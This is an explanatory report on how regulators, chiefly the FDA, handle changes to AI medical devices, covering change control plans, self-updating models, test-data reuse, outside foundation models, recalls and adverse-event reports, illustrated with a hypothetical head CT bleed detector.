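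The study is good evidence that the update did no great harm to patients like these. But a ten-point margin is wide for a test that originally detected 41% of IPF cases, because it would allow a new version to miss almost a quarter of the cases its predecessor detected. The added information also didn't help with the hardest cases, since both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF patients whose breathing was still fairly normal.

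Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, because neither version could have easier cases. But the data came from registries and trials that collected it between 2005 and 2018, so the test can't show how version 2 performs on scanners introduced since then. FDA's guidance recommends adding newer data for that reason. The company also already knew how version 1 had done on these patients. If it tests versions 3 and 4 on them too, it could gradually fit the software to the test. Even a smaller set of recent patients would have made the evidence stronger.

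### How many devices have plans?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked for these plans among AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found them for 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

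Other counts differ, but most AI devices have no plan whichever count is right. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, counts 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 the other study found for 2024. FDA's records may explain some of this discrepancy, since the agency's database and the device's public summary did not match for nine of the 34 devices.

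The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm, so the head CT plan would be fairly typical. Across all medical fields, the preprint counts 170 devices with plans, including some devices without AI. Of the 37 in radiology, 34 were AI devices.

Hospitals can learn only part of what these plans allow. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 90% of the public summaries listed the planned changes, 83% described the protocol, and 72% reported all four elements they looked for. The radiology preprint found no summary that described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans that FDA reviewed may contain both, but a hospital that can't see those plans doesn't know when to expect a new version or what would prompt one.

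Dabek and colleagues could not identify what is holding manufacturers back. Cost is one plausible reason, because a company has to design tests for changes it may never make. The narrow range of permitted changes may be another. In November 2024, BioWorld reported that two industry groups had criticised the limits in FDA's separate draft guidance on plans for all devices. Baumhardt also notes a procedural obstacle. A manufacturer can't establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a submission type for changes to a company's own device, although it may be able to amend an existing plan that way.

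Change plans may become more common now that one alternative, an exemption from 510(k) review, is unavailable. According to the radiology preprint, FDA denied a petition, apparently Harrison.ai's, to exempt computer-aided detection software. In the preprint's interpretation, the denial confirms that FDA prefers change plans for handling modifications after sale.

### Rules outside the United States

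In September 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, released a draft called N90, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The draft closely resembles FDA's guidance. It calls for a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment, and for manufacturers to have a way to stop changes that can't meet their criteria from reaching users. Because it covers all medical device software, not only AI, it doesn't list retraining as a separate component. The draft has no legal force, and it warns that some countries may not accept change plans at all. A manufacturer that sells in several countries might therefore release an update in one while waiting for permission in another.

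That could easily happen between the United States and the European Union. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) discusses two provisions of the Act that already recognise predetermined changes. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The Act gives much less detail than FDA about what such a description must contain. Its high-risk requirements also won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, after EU legislators postponed them in July 2026.

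Even then, the AI Act would solve only part of the problem, because under the EU's Medical Device Regulation an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment by a notified body. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the Regulation. The manufacturer would submit a plan with its original application and could later make the planned changes without a new authorisation. As of 26 August 2026, the proposal was still before the legislature, and a European Parliament committee had drafted amendments, according to Freyer and colleagues. Until it becomes law, the head CT manufacturer may need its notified body's approval in Europe to add the third scanner maker, even if it has an authorised plan in the United States.

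In 2023, Britain's MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five guiding principles for change plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. The IMDRF draft uses the same five. The principles describe a good plan for British manufacturers, but they are not law, and following them doesn't by itself exempt a manufacturer from having a change reviewed.

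### Unforeseen changes and unforeseen failures

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the European proposal but object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. They say that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices. They add that American manufacturers get only as much flexibility as the regulator is willing to accept.

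A plan permits only the changes it describes, which may not include the repair for an unforeseen failure. Suppose hospitals start to install software that removes noise from CT images, and this causes the head CT device to miss more bleeds. The manufacturer could retrain its model on the processed images, but its plan covers only retraining for a third maker's scanners. It would need a new 510(k), and hospitals might have to wait months for the repair. A broader plan, allowing retraining after any change in image quality, would avoid the delay. But reviewers could not judge in advance whether one test would be adequate for every such change, and FDA would probably reject the plan as too vague.

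This objection is mainly about speed. An unforeseen change still goes through ordinary review, so patients get the same protection as they would without plans. Safety is a bigger concern when a foreseen change fails in an unforeseen way.

Defenders of change plans can rightly reply that a protocol can reject an update even if nobody predicted how it would fail. Suppose that retraining on the third maker's scans makes the head CT model miss every bleed of one type on the original makers' scans, for reasons nobody understands. If the old version detected these bleeds and they make up 2% of the total, the test on the original makers' scans should contain about 12 of them. Sensitivity would fall by two percentage points, and with the 30 other disagreements between the versions, the confidence interval for the change would extend to about −4 points. The update would fail, and hospitals would keep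 the old version.

The protection is weaker for rarer failures. If the type made up 0.5% of bleeds, the test would contain about three examples. The interval would reach only about −2.4, so the update would pass. A hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year would miss five more, all of that type. Neither test could detect a change in how radiologists respond to the alerts, since both use stored scans.

An ordinary 510(k) with the same test would have the same weaknesses, but an FDA reviewer would see the results before release and might ask for a breakdown by type of bleed. Under a plan, nobody outside the company has to see them. Reviewers can make up for some of this by adding a step to the protocol before they authorise it, such as requiring the manufacturer to have radiologists examine every bleed that the old version detected and the new one missed. In the last example there would be about 18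 such bleeds, and a radiologist who found that three were of the same rare type would have good reason to stop the release.

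## Checking devices that keep changing

Under a change plan, the manufacturer's staff still decide whether to release each update. They can study the results, ask a radiologist about an odd pattern and hold the update back. A self-updating model changes without that check. Suppose the head CT manufacturer wants its software to retrain itself every month on new scans from 20 hospitals and install the result automatically. None of the retrained models exists when FDA makes its decision, so the reviewer has to judge the procedure that will produce them.

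### Approving an update procedure

FDA will consider change plans with automatic updates, weighing the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes, and its own experience with plans of this kind. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the range of these updates, but it doesn't say what the boundaries should be. For the head CT software, they might look like this:

| Part of the procedure | Limit |
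| --- | --- |
| Training data | Scans from the two named scanner makers, each labelled by two radiologists |
| What may change | The model's final layer; the alert threshold stays fixed |
| Frequency | Once a month |
| Release test | The new, current and original versions all read 600 fresh scans with bleeds and 600 without |
| Size of change | At most 2% of scans switch between flagged and unflagged, compared with the original version |
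| Fallback | The software restores the original version if the share of scans it flags leaves the range of 14% to 22% |

The 2% limit on switched scans could still allow a large drop in sensitivity. In a hospital with 10,000 scans a year, it allows 200 to switch. If 1,000 of the year's scans showed bleeds, and all 200 switched scans were bleeds that the software used to flag, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 70%. The release test therefore has to provide most of the protection, and the reviewer needs to know how often it would accept a harmful update or reject a good one.

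The manufacturer can estimate both rates by running the update procedure on three years of archived scans, month by month, as if the software were in use. It checks each of the 36 resulting models on a large set of scans that the procedure never uses. It then repeats the process with deliberate faults, such as a month in which a tenth of the labels are wrong. If the release test blocks all 60 independent harmful updates it is given, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the share it would let through. That bound applies only to the kinds of fault that the engineers thought to add.

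Authorised devices have generally had locked models, and no public record clearly identifies one whose model retrains itself after sale. FDA authorised its first change plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, but a device with a plan doesn't necessarily update itself, because staff can carry out every update. Public summaries often don't show whether a model is locked, so outsiders may have missed an exception.

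Some devices adjust to each patient, for instance by raising an insulin dose after a week of high readings. If the rule for adjusting the dose never changes, the device isn't self-updating in this sense.

### The debate over locked models

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, use the term "update problem" for the regulator's choice between authorising only the version it reviewed and authorising a model that goes on learning. They argue that locking a model does not make it safe, because a locked model repeats mistakes that newer data could correct and is still exposed to distribution shift. They want regulators to focus more on continuously monitoring these risks and less on planning future changes to the algorithm. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) similarly lists failing to deal adequately with self-updating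 systems among the ways a poor regulatory response can create hazards.

There are good reasons to prove that a locked version works before allowing updates. A model that changes during a clinical study may not meet FDA's requirement for a standardised test device. A locked version also provides a fixed standard for later updates to meet and a version hospitals can return to if an update goes wrong. If a radiologist reports that a locked model missed a bleed, engineers can run the scan again and reproduce the error. With a self-updating model, they can do this only if the manufacturer has kept every past version and a record of which one analysed each scan.

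Retraining also does not always improve a model. Connor, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science*, studied a model that predicts from a drug's chemical structure whether the drug can injure the liver. The locked version was developed with 753 drugs approved before 1997. They split 249 later drugs into five groups by approval date, tested the model on each group in turn, and retrained it on more and more of the other four. The retrained versions did better than the locked one on one group, about as well on two, and worse on the other two.

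Each group had only 44 to 61 drugs, and retraining never added more than 205, so the experiment can't show that new data is useless. A model that analyses scans may also behave differently from one that analyses molecules. But the result is a good reason not to assume that retraining improves a model.

For most devices, a series of locked versions seems better than continual retraining. A hospital with 10,000 head scans a year adds about 27 a night, roughly three of them with a bleed, so nightly retraining would gain very little over a tested release every three months. Faster updating makes more sense where conditions change quickly, such as when a model predicts infections during an epidemic. Babic and colleagues' case for monitoring applies to both locked and continually retrained models.

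### How small losses add up

Small losses can add up over a series of updates, as they can along a chain of predicates. Suppose the head CT software may install any update whose sensitivity, the share of bleeds it detects, is at most two percentage points below the current version's. Ten updates, each two points worse than the last, would all pass, yet together they would lower sensitivity from 90% to 70%. If each update instead had to stay within two points of the original version, sensitivity could not fall below 88%, however many updates there were.

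Comparing each update only with the original would still allow a large drop in performance. If the software had improved to 94%, a single bad update could take it down to 88% and pass. Requiring both comparisons, as FDA recommends, limits the drop from any one update to two points and keeps performance from falling below 88%.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

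The figures above assume that the release test measures sensitivity exactly. A real test uses a sample, so a harmful update sometimes passes by luck. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A system that proposed a harmful update every night would install about 18 a year. Cutting the chance to 0.25% per test would lower the 64% to about 5%, but each test would need roughly twice as many scans to keep the same 80% chance of accepting a good update.

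Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, treat the problem as a long series of statistical tests. They simulated several policies that decide automatically whether to approve each proposed modification. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that had no guaranteed limit on errors. They also designed two policies with such limits, one on the expected number of bad approvals over a period and the other on bad approvals as a proportion of all approvals.

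These two policies combine three statistical methods:

- **Alpha-investing** gives the developer an allowance for error. Each test spends some of it, and each approval earns some back, so a developer who keeps proposing poor updates faces stricter and stricter tests.
- **Group-sequential testing** allows repeated checks of the same update as data arrive, without raising the overall chance of a wrong approval.
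- **Gate-keeping** puts the comparisons in a fixed order, and an update must pass each one before it can go on to the next.

In the simulations, the two policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates that the looser policies would have approved. But the guarantees hold only if the patients and the data source stay the same. Manufacturers want self-updating models largely because patients and equipment change, so the guarantees are weakest when manufacturers most want to update. A reviewer could use such a policy to limit the number of updates that pass by chance, but would still need recent test data from the hospitals that will receive the update.

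### Wearing out a test set

All of these policies depend on reliable test results, and testing repeatedly on the same scans makes the results less reliable. This happens even if developers never see the scans, because they can learn a lot about them from the scores alone.

Suppose a program guesses at random which of 1,000 test CT scans show a bleed. It makes 400 complete sets of guesses and receives only the accuracy of each set. It reverses every guess in any set that scores below 50%, then takes a majority vote across the 400 sets for each scan. The final answers will be right for about 69% of the test scans, although the program would still be right for only half of any new scans. No manufacturer would do this on purpose, but an automatic procedure that tries many small changes and keeps those that raise the score can gradually inflate the test score in the same way.

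In *Test Data Reuse for Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Learning Algorithms*, Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018) simulated repeatedly modifying a model and evaluating it on the same test set. The model became fitted to that set even when the developer received only an overall performance figure, and the reported performance became too optimistic.

They then tried Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues that restricts what the developer learns. A program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data. If the difference is within a threshold, the program reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, it reports the test score with random noise added. Suppose the threshold is two points and a model scores 93% in training. If it scores 92.5% on the test, the developer sees 93%. If it scores 88%, the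 developer might see 88.6%. The test set allows a limited number of these disclosures, after which the manufacturer has to replace it.

In the simulations, Thresholdout greatly reduced the overfitting and made the reported results only slightly less certain. It would be harder to use with the head CT device's 600 bleeds. With so few scans, the noise needed to hide the influence of individual scans could also hide a real loss of one or two points.

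A simpler way to limit disclosure is to tell the developer only whether an update passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Algorithmic Modification with Test Data Reuse*, note that existing methods do this but also apply a stricter standard to every test, to allow for all the modifications a developer might try, which blocks many good updates. They propose procedures that carry the unused error allowance from each approved update over to later tests and account for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, these procedures approved substantially more of the beneficial updates while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

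Collecting fresh test data for each update is the most dependable way to keep developers from learning too much about the test data, if the manufacturer has the resources. Twenty hospitals that each see 1,000 bleeds a year would supply 600 new cases in about 11 days. But if three radiologists each spent five minutes on every one of the 1,200 scans in the release test, each monthly update would take 300 hours of their time. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this problem, but its guidance sets no limit on the number of uses.

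### Letting each hospital's copy adapt

Instead of giving every hospital the same model, a manufacturer may want each copy to adapt to its own hospital's patients and scanners. FDA's guidance allows for this and gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. In that example, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition, checks the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs it only at the sites it suits.

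Local adaptation can correct a mismatch between a hospital and the original training data, but it leaves much less evidence about each version. A hospital with 60 bleeds a year might find that its adapted copy detects 54 of them, or 90%. The confidence interval would run from about 80% to 95%, so a year of data would be too little to distinguish an improvement from a serious loss.

Problems also become harder to trace when hospitals use different versions of a model. If 1,000 hospitals use the same model and it starts to miss a type of bleed, their reports all concern the same fault, but if each hospital has a different one, two similar reports may have unrelated causes. FDA recommends that labelling describe the version each user has, including any site-specific changes, and asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different updates. Both steps seem essential, because otherwise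 an investigator couldn't tell which model had produced the error.

The manufacturer can reduce these difficulties by letting hospitals adjust only the alert threshold, within a tested range. In the earlier example, the software detected 90% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 10% of other scans at its original threshold, compared with 95% and 20% at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add alerts, so on the same patients, any setting in between must detect 90% to 95% of bleeds and wrongly flag 10% to 20% of other scans. Testing the two ends of the range therefore establishes limits on performance at every setting a hospital could choose. Those limits would not necessarily hold after retraining, because a retrained model can lose some alerts while gaining others.

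### When a device shapes its own training data

A self-updating model usually learns from records of ordinary care, and its output influences those records. In the invented reader study, radiologists who used the software found 97% of the bleeds it flagged but only 70% of those it missed. At a hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year, the software flags 900 and the radiologists confirm 873 of them. It misses 100, of which the radiologists find 70. The other 30 enter the records as normal scans. If the software retrains on these records, those 30 misses are counted as correct answers.

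The same records also make the software look better than it is. They contain 943 bleeds, of which the software flagged 873, so its sensitivity appears to be 92.6% when it is really 90%. If radiologists came to trust the software so much that they found only 40 of the 100 bleeds it missed, its apparent sensitivity would rise to 95.6%. A release test based on routine reports could therefore show an improvement while more patients went undiagnosed.

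Successful treatment can also distort the data a model retrains on. Suppose software warns that an intensive care patient will soon become unstable, and a nurse acts in time to prevent it. The record shows an alarm followed by a stable patient, which looks like a false alarm. A model that retrains on enough of these cases may stop giving warnings that worked.

To break the loop, the manufacturer needs some labels that don't depend on the software's output. It could have radiologists reread a random sample of unflagged scans without knowing what the software did. In the example hospital, rereading 5% of the 8,200 unflagged scans would find about five bleeds a year that the software missed, only one or two of which the original radiologist had also missed. Many hospitals would have to pool their results. Later scans and diagnoses can reveal further errors, though perhaps months after the model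 has learned from the wrong label. For the intensive care software, the manufacturer would also need a record of what staff did after each alarm, so that it could avoid counting an alarm as false when staff had prevented the emergency.

### Models that another company can change

A device can also change when another company updates a model it relies on. Suppose an insulin product sends patients' messages to a foundation model on another company's servers. That company updates the model to give shorter answers, and the model no longer records "a bit shaky since lunch" as a symptom. The product now misses a warning sign, even though its manufacturer changed nothing.

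Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an outside model can influence when a device refuses a request, what content it permits and how it formats its output, while the manufacturer may have little information about the model. Even a format change can cause harm, for instance if the device's ordinary code can no longer read a glucose value correctly. Lenz identifies a gap in the quality rules. They require new verification when a design changes after release, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change by its manufacturer.

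Some devices with a foundation model avoid this problem. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists two Aidoc products for flagging urgent CT scans, cleared in January and February 2026, whose public summaries describe them as "foundation model-based". Aidoc developed the model itself, so it can decide when the model changes.

A manufacturer that relies on someone else's model can ask for version pinning, which keeps the device on one named version after the owner releases a newer one. This gives the manufacturer something close to a locked model. The owner could still change a content filter or other software around the pinned version, so the contract should cover that software too. If the owner publishes the model's weights, the manufacturer can run its own copy and control the whole system, but it then has to find and install security fixes itself.

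Pinned versions eventually become unavailable, so the contract also needs a notice period. If tests of a replacement take six weeks and a new 510(k) takes the median 134 days, the manufacturer needs almost six months. Ninety days' notice would be enough only if FDA didn't have to review the replacement first.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and assess changes to outside models. According to Arnold & Porter, the options it is considering for changes in general range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A change plan could cover some anticipated changes. An authorisation requirement for every model update would be hard to apply when the model's owner can replace it without asking the manufacturer. The manufacturer's contract with the owner is therefore an important part of the evidence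 for a device that uses such a model.

Manufacturers can look for unannounced changes by rerunning a benchmark. Innolitics proposed nightly runs to FDA in 2024. Suppose a device handles 500 test conversations every night and has a 2% chance of failing each one. If the manufacturer investigates whenever a night's run has 19 or more failures, it will have about two false alarms a year. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the first run after it has about a 90% chance of triggering an investigation.

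The same rule would usually miss an update that broke only three conversations, even if all three were emergencies. The manufacturer should therefore also compare each critical conversation with its own past results. It should keep these conversations out of the test that decides whether a replacement model is acceptable, because engineers who see the failures every night will learn which conversations are being used.

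FDA has suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to give reviewers more information about outside models. The model's owner would send confidential information to FDA, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their submissions with the owner's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compared the file with FDA's files for drugs, which let the maker of a gel capsule show the agency its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsule.

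According to Innolitics, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, safeguards, and "update notification commitments". Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

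The file would help a reviewer judge what might go wrong with a model, but owners may not bother to submit one. FDA's paper acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics suggests that a file could attract customers, which may be true for companies that sell mainly to healthcare but is less persuasive for those that do little of their business there. A file can also go out of date as soon as the owner changes the model, so the notification commitments are probably its most useful part, provided that the manufacturer's contract makes them binding.

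Reviewers should also ask what happens if the model's owner retires a pinned version before its replacement has passed the manufacturer's tests. Without a fallback, the manufacturer would have to withdraw the device or run it on a model that had not passed. An insulin product, for example, could turn off its chat function and have patients enter their readings and symptoms by keypad until the new model passed.

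## Deciding on approval when failures may remain

After testing, the reviewer still has to decide whether to approve a device that probably has undiscovered failures. The record of earlier AI devices gives a rough idea of how often such failures are found after sale.

### What recalls show

Under US law, a recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that breaks the rules FDA enforces. For software, a recall often means a patch, and hospitals may keep using the product.

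In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. These included 109 recalls attributed to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 attributed to delayed or lost function.

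Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This may be partly because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also used a method that allows for short follow-up, and estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with another 4.8% over the next four years combined. The early cluster therefore looks real, and they suggest that 510(k) review may overlook early failures.

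In their most quoted result, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar raw difference among the 903 devices in Windecker's survey. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

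Hardware may explain some of the difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with equipment, but 2.1% of standalone software. A CT scanner with an AI feature has motors and cables that can fail, and its maker may have had less reason to run a clinical study of the AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues did, and the gap shrank. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely. These studies don't establish that weak premarket evidence leads to more recalls, though it may well do so.

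The causes are also hard to determine. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined 162 recalls of AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Software design was the stated cause of 42%, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. The stated causes come mainly from manufacturers' own analyses, and "software design" could mean a model that misses bleeds or ordinary code that attaches an alert to the wrong patient.

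### What adverse event reports leave out

Manufacturers must also tell FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the 943 reports mentioned earlier, which FDA received from 2010 to 2023.

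Two product categories, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of them, but that can't be right, because the four largest categories in its table add up to only 82%. By either figure, most AI devices have few reports or none.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. In 73%, FDA's database didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports were classed as deaths, but according to both, the device was not to blame. Nobody knows how often each device was used, so the counts can't be turned into rates. The glucose monitor's maker may also be more diligent about reporting than other makers.

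A device with few reports can still have a serious problem. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reporting system is also poorly suited to catching a model's errors. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients with that estimate have the disease, the device is clearly wrong, but no one could tell from any single case.

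The same is true of the head CT software. At a hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year, a device with 90% sensitivity misses 100 of them when it is working as labelled. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would miss 200, and each miss would look just like the expected ones. Radiologists who found the alerts useless might ignore them without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send FDA quarterly updates on changes to the training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance. These updates would be much more informative than individual complaints.

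### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation republished in Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more, ten of them involving injuries (*AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea*, VICE). Many of the reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

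Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries. Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* also reports that injured patients have sued and claim that Acclarent lowered its safety standards.

The jump in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the algorithm was at fault. If surgeons did 12 times as many operations with the new version as with the old one, the rate of reports would barely have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. To find out, investigators would need the number of operations with each version and a log of what the screen showed during each incident. A reviewer can ask for such a log before authorising a device, when it is still inexpensive to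 build in.

### The reviewer's options

A reviewer who is worried about remaining failures can do more than approve or refuse. The options depend on the route.

| Option | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Find the device not substantially equivalent | Decline the request | Deny approval |
| Ask for more data | Yes, if needed to decide on equivalence | Yes | Yes, including another trial |
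| Narrow the intended use | Yes, usually by agreement with the manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
| Require human confirmation | Through the intended use, labelling or existing special controls | Also through new special controls | Also as a condition of approval |
| Add special controls | Existing ones apply; new ones need a separate legal step | Yes, as part of the grant | No; conditions of approval do this job |
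| Leave out the change plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require a postmarket study | By a section 522 order, if the device qualifies | By a section 522 order or a special control | By a section 522 order or as a condition of approval |

Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA order a manufacturer to collect data after sale on certain class II and class III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) gives implanted heart devices and automated insulin delivery as examples of products that may need such studies. The head CT software might also qualify, since a late reading can be fatal, but its manufacturer could argue that radiologists read every scan anyway.

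Viz ICH, a real bleed-detection product, shows how a narrower use and human confirmation work in practice. FDA cleared it in March 2020 in the same category as the invented device. According to Innolitics' summary, it is contraindicated for scans from any scanner not made by General Electric or its subsidiaries, even if the images are technically adequate. Users are also told not to rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis.

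Narrowing the approved use is often the best answer when the reviewer can say which uses the evidence doesn't cover. The manufacturer loses some customers, and patients at hospitals with other scanners lose whatever benefit the software would have brought. Narrowing the use also doesn't address a failure that could happen on any scanner. Requiring a person to confirm the device's output covers more kinds of failure, but only if that person has the time and information to disagree with the device. Authorising the device without its change plan is a mild step, since it doesn't affect the version already tested.

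### A decision that turns on an unmeasured rate

Suppose the head CT manufacturer has good results on stored scans but hasn't studied radiologists using the software. At the hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year, the software flags 900, and radiologists read those scans 50 minutes sooner than before. The scans with the 100 missed bleeds wait about 11 minutes longer. These figures are realistic for this kind of product. mlHealth 360's bleed software detects 87% of bleeds with 89% specificity, according to AuntMinnie's *mlHealth 360 secures FDA 510(k) for ICH triage tool*.

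Suppose reading a bleed 50 minutes sooner prevents serious injury in 1% of patients. The software would then prevent nine serious injuries a year. At the same rate per minute, the extra 11-minute wait for patients whose bleeds it misses would cause about 0.2 serious injuries a year.

Nobody has measured how often radiologists would leave a scan for the next shift because it has no alert. Suppose that when they do this with a missed bleed, the delay causes a serious injury in 30% of cases. The last column of the table shows the results if the hospital's system moves any scan that has waited two hours to the front of the queue, which cuts that risk to 3%.

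| Share of missed bleeds left for the next shift | Patients injured per year | Net patients spared | Net patients spared with a two-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 9.2 | −0.2 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 15.2 | −6.2 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 30.2 | −21.2 | 5.8 |

Without the time limit, the software does more good than harm only if radiologists postpone fewer than about 29% of the missed bleeds. More tests on stored scans wouldn't help the reviewer settle this, because the uncertainty is about how radiologists will behave.

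A small study might not settle the question either. If radiologists postponed two of 20 missed bleeds, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 30%, which just includes the break-even point. If they postponed six of 60, the interval would run from about 5% to 20%, and the reviewer could authorise the software with some confidence. Four hospitals of this size would have 60 missed bleeds in about two months.

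Waiting for the study can also harm patients, so asking for more data is not always the safer choice. If 100 hospitals would otherwise have started using the software and the true share is 10%, a six-month delay leaves about 290 patients with injuries that the software would have prevented. If the true share is 50%, the same delay protects about 310 patients.

The time limit is the better solution because with it, the software does more good than harm in every row, even if radiologists postpone every missed bleed. The reviewer therefore no longer needs to know how often this happens. But a time limit won't work for every failure, such as when a radiologist opens the scan on time but skims it and misses the bleed.

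The 1% and the 30% are also guesses. If earlier reading spares only 0.5% of patients, the break-even share falls to about 15%, and the result of six in 60 is no longer enough to decide. The version with the time limit still comes out ahead, by at least 1.4 patients a year. A reviewer should prefer a decision that still holds when estimates like these change over one that depends on a single estimate.

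In a 510(k) review, the FDA compares new software with its predicate rather than with having no device. If nobody has measured how radiologists respond to either one, the new software can be substantially equivalent even though the net benefit of both is unknown.

### Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible parts of a monitoring programme.

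- The manufacturer reruns the device's benchmark at intervals and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.
- Clinicians regularly review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer watches for falling performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

Each would catch different problems. Rerunning a benchmark can reveal that another company has changed the foundation model, but not that the patients have changed, because the test cases are the same. A locked bleed detector would get the same score every time. Clinicians who review real cases can notice new kinds of patients and errors, but they see only a small share of cases. Automatic checks can cover every case, but they usually give only weak evidence of a problem. If the head CT software flagged 14% of scans instead of the usual 18%, the model could be failing, or a smaller share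 of patients could have had bleeds that month.

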